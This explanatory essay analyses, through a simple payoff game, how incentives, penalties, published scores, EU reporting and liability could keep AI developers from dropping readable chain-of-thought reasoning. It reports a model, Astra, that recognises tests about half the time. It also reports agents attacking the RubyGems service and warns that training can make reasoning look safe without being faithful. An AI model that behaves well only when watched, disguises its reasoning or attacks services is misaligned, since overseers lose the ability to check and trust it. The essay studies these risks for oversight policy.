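Customers could remove the incentive to drop readability if enough of them insisted on readable reasoning. Suppose hospitals and banks refuse to buy models that nobody can monitor, so a developer that drops readability gains only 0.5 from extra customers instead of 3. It would then earn 9.5 if it alone dropped readability, less than the 10 it earns if both it and its rival keep it. If its rival dropped readability, the developer would still earn more by keeping its own (9.5) than by dropping it too (9).

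Most customers can't check for themselves, however, because developers often hide the full reasoning. OpenAI has done so since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says the company did this mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it, but also to stop competitors from copying the model. Korbak and colleagues also worry that if users could read everything, a developer might train the model to write reasoning that looks safe, to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment. They made no recommendation on whether to show users the reasoning. Customers would therefore need a trustworthy score more than the text.

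A penalty works if it exceeds the gain of 2 from dropping readability. The penalty must be larger if the regulator may miss violations. If the regulator detects only half of them, the penalty must exceed 4.

The penalty needed to stop developers from dropping readability also rises with the cost of readability. If dropping it saves 3 in computation instead of 1, two developers that both drop it earn 11 each, more than the 10 they each earn by keeping it. They would no longer want a shared standard even if everyone obeyed it, and only outsiders would lose if both dropped readability. The penalty would have to exceed 4 even with perfect detection. If the cost of readability grows as models improve, developers will be easier to persuade now than later.

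### Published scores and reports to the EU

Publishing scores, as Korbak and colleagues request, is the remedy that costs the least. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer). A developer can obtain both by giving a standard prompt to any generally capable language model. The measures don't directly test whether a monitor catches misbehaviour, but the expense of testing is a weak reason not to publish any scores.

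Comparing developers is harder. In its December study, OpenAI compared its models only with three outside models that gave full access to their reasoning. It can't run the same tests on a competitor's hidden reasoning, and customers can't check OpenAI's scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers that published an *Issue Brief* (2026) on monitorability, could help its members agree on a common test, but an auditor with access to each company's reasoning records would still need to run it.

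Voluntary publication can also put the most open company at a disadvantage. OpenAI drew critical headlines when it disclosed Astra's fall in monitorability, and a rival that publishes no score can avoid such coverage. Publishing a score also does not prevent a company from releasing a model. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI released Astra after testers told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

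In the European Union, developers that follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI send a report on each of the most advanced models to their regulator, the AI Office. Constantin explains that the code turns the monitorability reporting that the 2025 paper requested into an official filing. A regulator can see confidential details that a company would leave out of a system card and can compare reports from different developers.

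But the code is voluntary, and a duty to report a low score does not stop a developer from releasing the model. In the two-developer game, reports change the payoffs only if the AI Office responds to them or if they make a broken agreement easier to detect.

### A common minimum

Pachocki goes further and calls for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. According to Axios, he told reporters that OpenAI was discussing concrete standards with outside organisations. If every developer had to meet the same minimum, none could win customers by falling below it. OpenAI would presumably prefer regulators to set a minimum that its own models can meet.

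The measure a rule uses matters as much as the level it requires. If the rule required a high legibility score, developers could train their models to write clearer reasoning, but Korbak and colleagues warn that such training may make the text less faithful to what the model is doing. The score would improve while monitoring got worse, much as banks cut their year-end positions without becoming simpler. A better test would check whether a monitor can catch known misbehaviour in situations the developer has not seen in advance.

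Even that test becomes less reliable if the model recognises it. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. A developer that passed might have a safe model, or one that behaves well mainly when it suspects a test. Regulators could also sample reasoning from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, but they would need to protect customers' private data.

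### Accountability after an incident

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including the July breach and an attack in May by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems. Independent researchers discovered the May attack only later.

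Their argument adds a reason to preserve readable reasoning even when it fails to prevent an accident. Investigators can often tell from network records which computers an agent entered, but reasoning written at the time greatly helps them determine whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, followed them or knowingly exceeded them. The answer affects what the developer should repair and may affect who should pay.

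In the game, if courts held missing reasoning against the developer, its expected accident losses from dropping readability might rise from 2 to 5. If it alone dropped readability, it would then earn a profit of 9, less than the 10 from keeping it. But like the maker of the more dangerous insulin pump, a developer that expects its records to be incriminating has a reason to avoid creating them unless the law requires them or makes their absence costly.

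### Whether other methods could replace readable reasoning

A developer might not need readable reasoning if it could monitor its models in another way. In OpenAI's December study, monitoring only actions and outputs performed far worse than monitoring reasoning. Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, which exist even when a model writes nothing. Pachocki sees great value in training monitors with direct access to activations, but wants to combine this with reading the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that such methods would need further research breakthroughs before developers could rely on them to oversee agents.

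They also caution against committing permanently to written reasoning in its current form, because a rule against all direct training of that reasoning could block methods that might make models substantially safer. After Astra, OpenAI stressed the need for ways to check models beyond reading their written reasoning.

New monitoring methods also cost money. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and monitoring activations would add to that cost. But if monitoring activations worked as well as reading the reasoning, a developer could use a faster model design without raising the risk of an accident, and the race would matter much less.

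OpenAI notes that researchers could use its December evaluations to compare monitors that read a network's internals. Regulators could therefore apply the common minimum to monitoring as a whole, and let a developer drop readable reasoning once another method catches as much misbehaviour on the same tests. Developers would then have a commercial reason to fund research into such methods, because success would free them from the monitorability tax.
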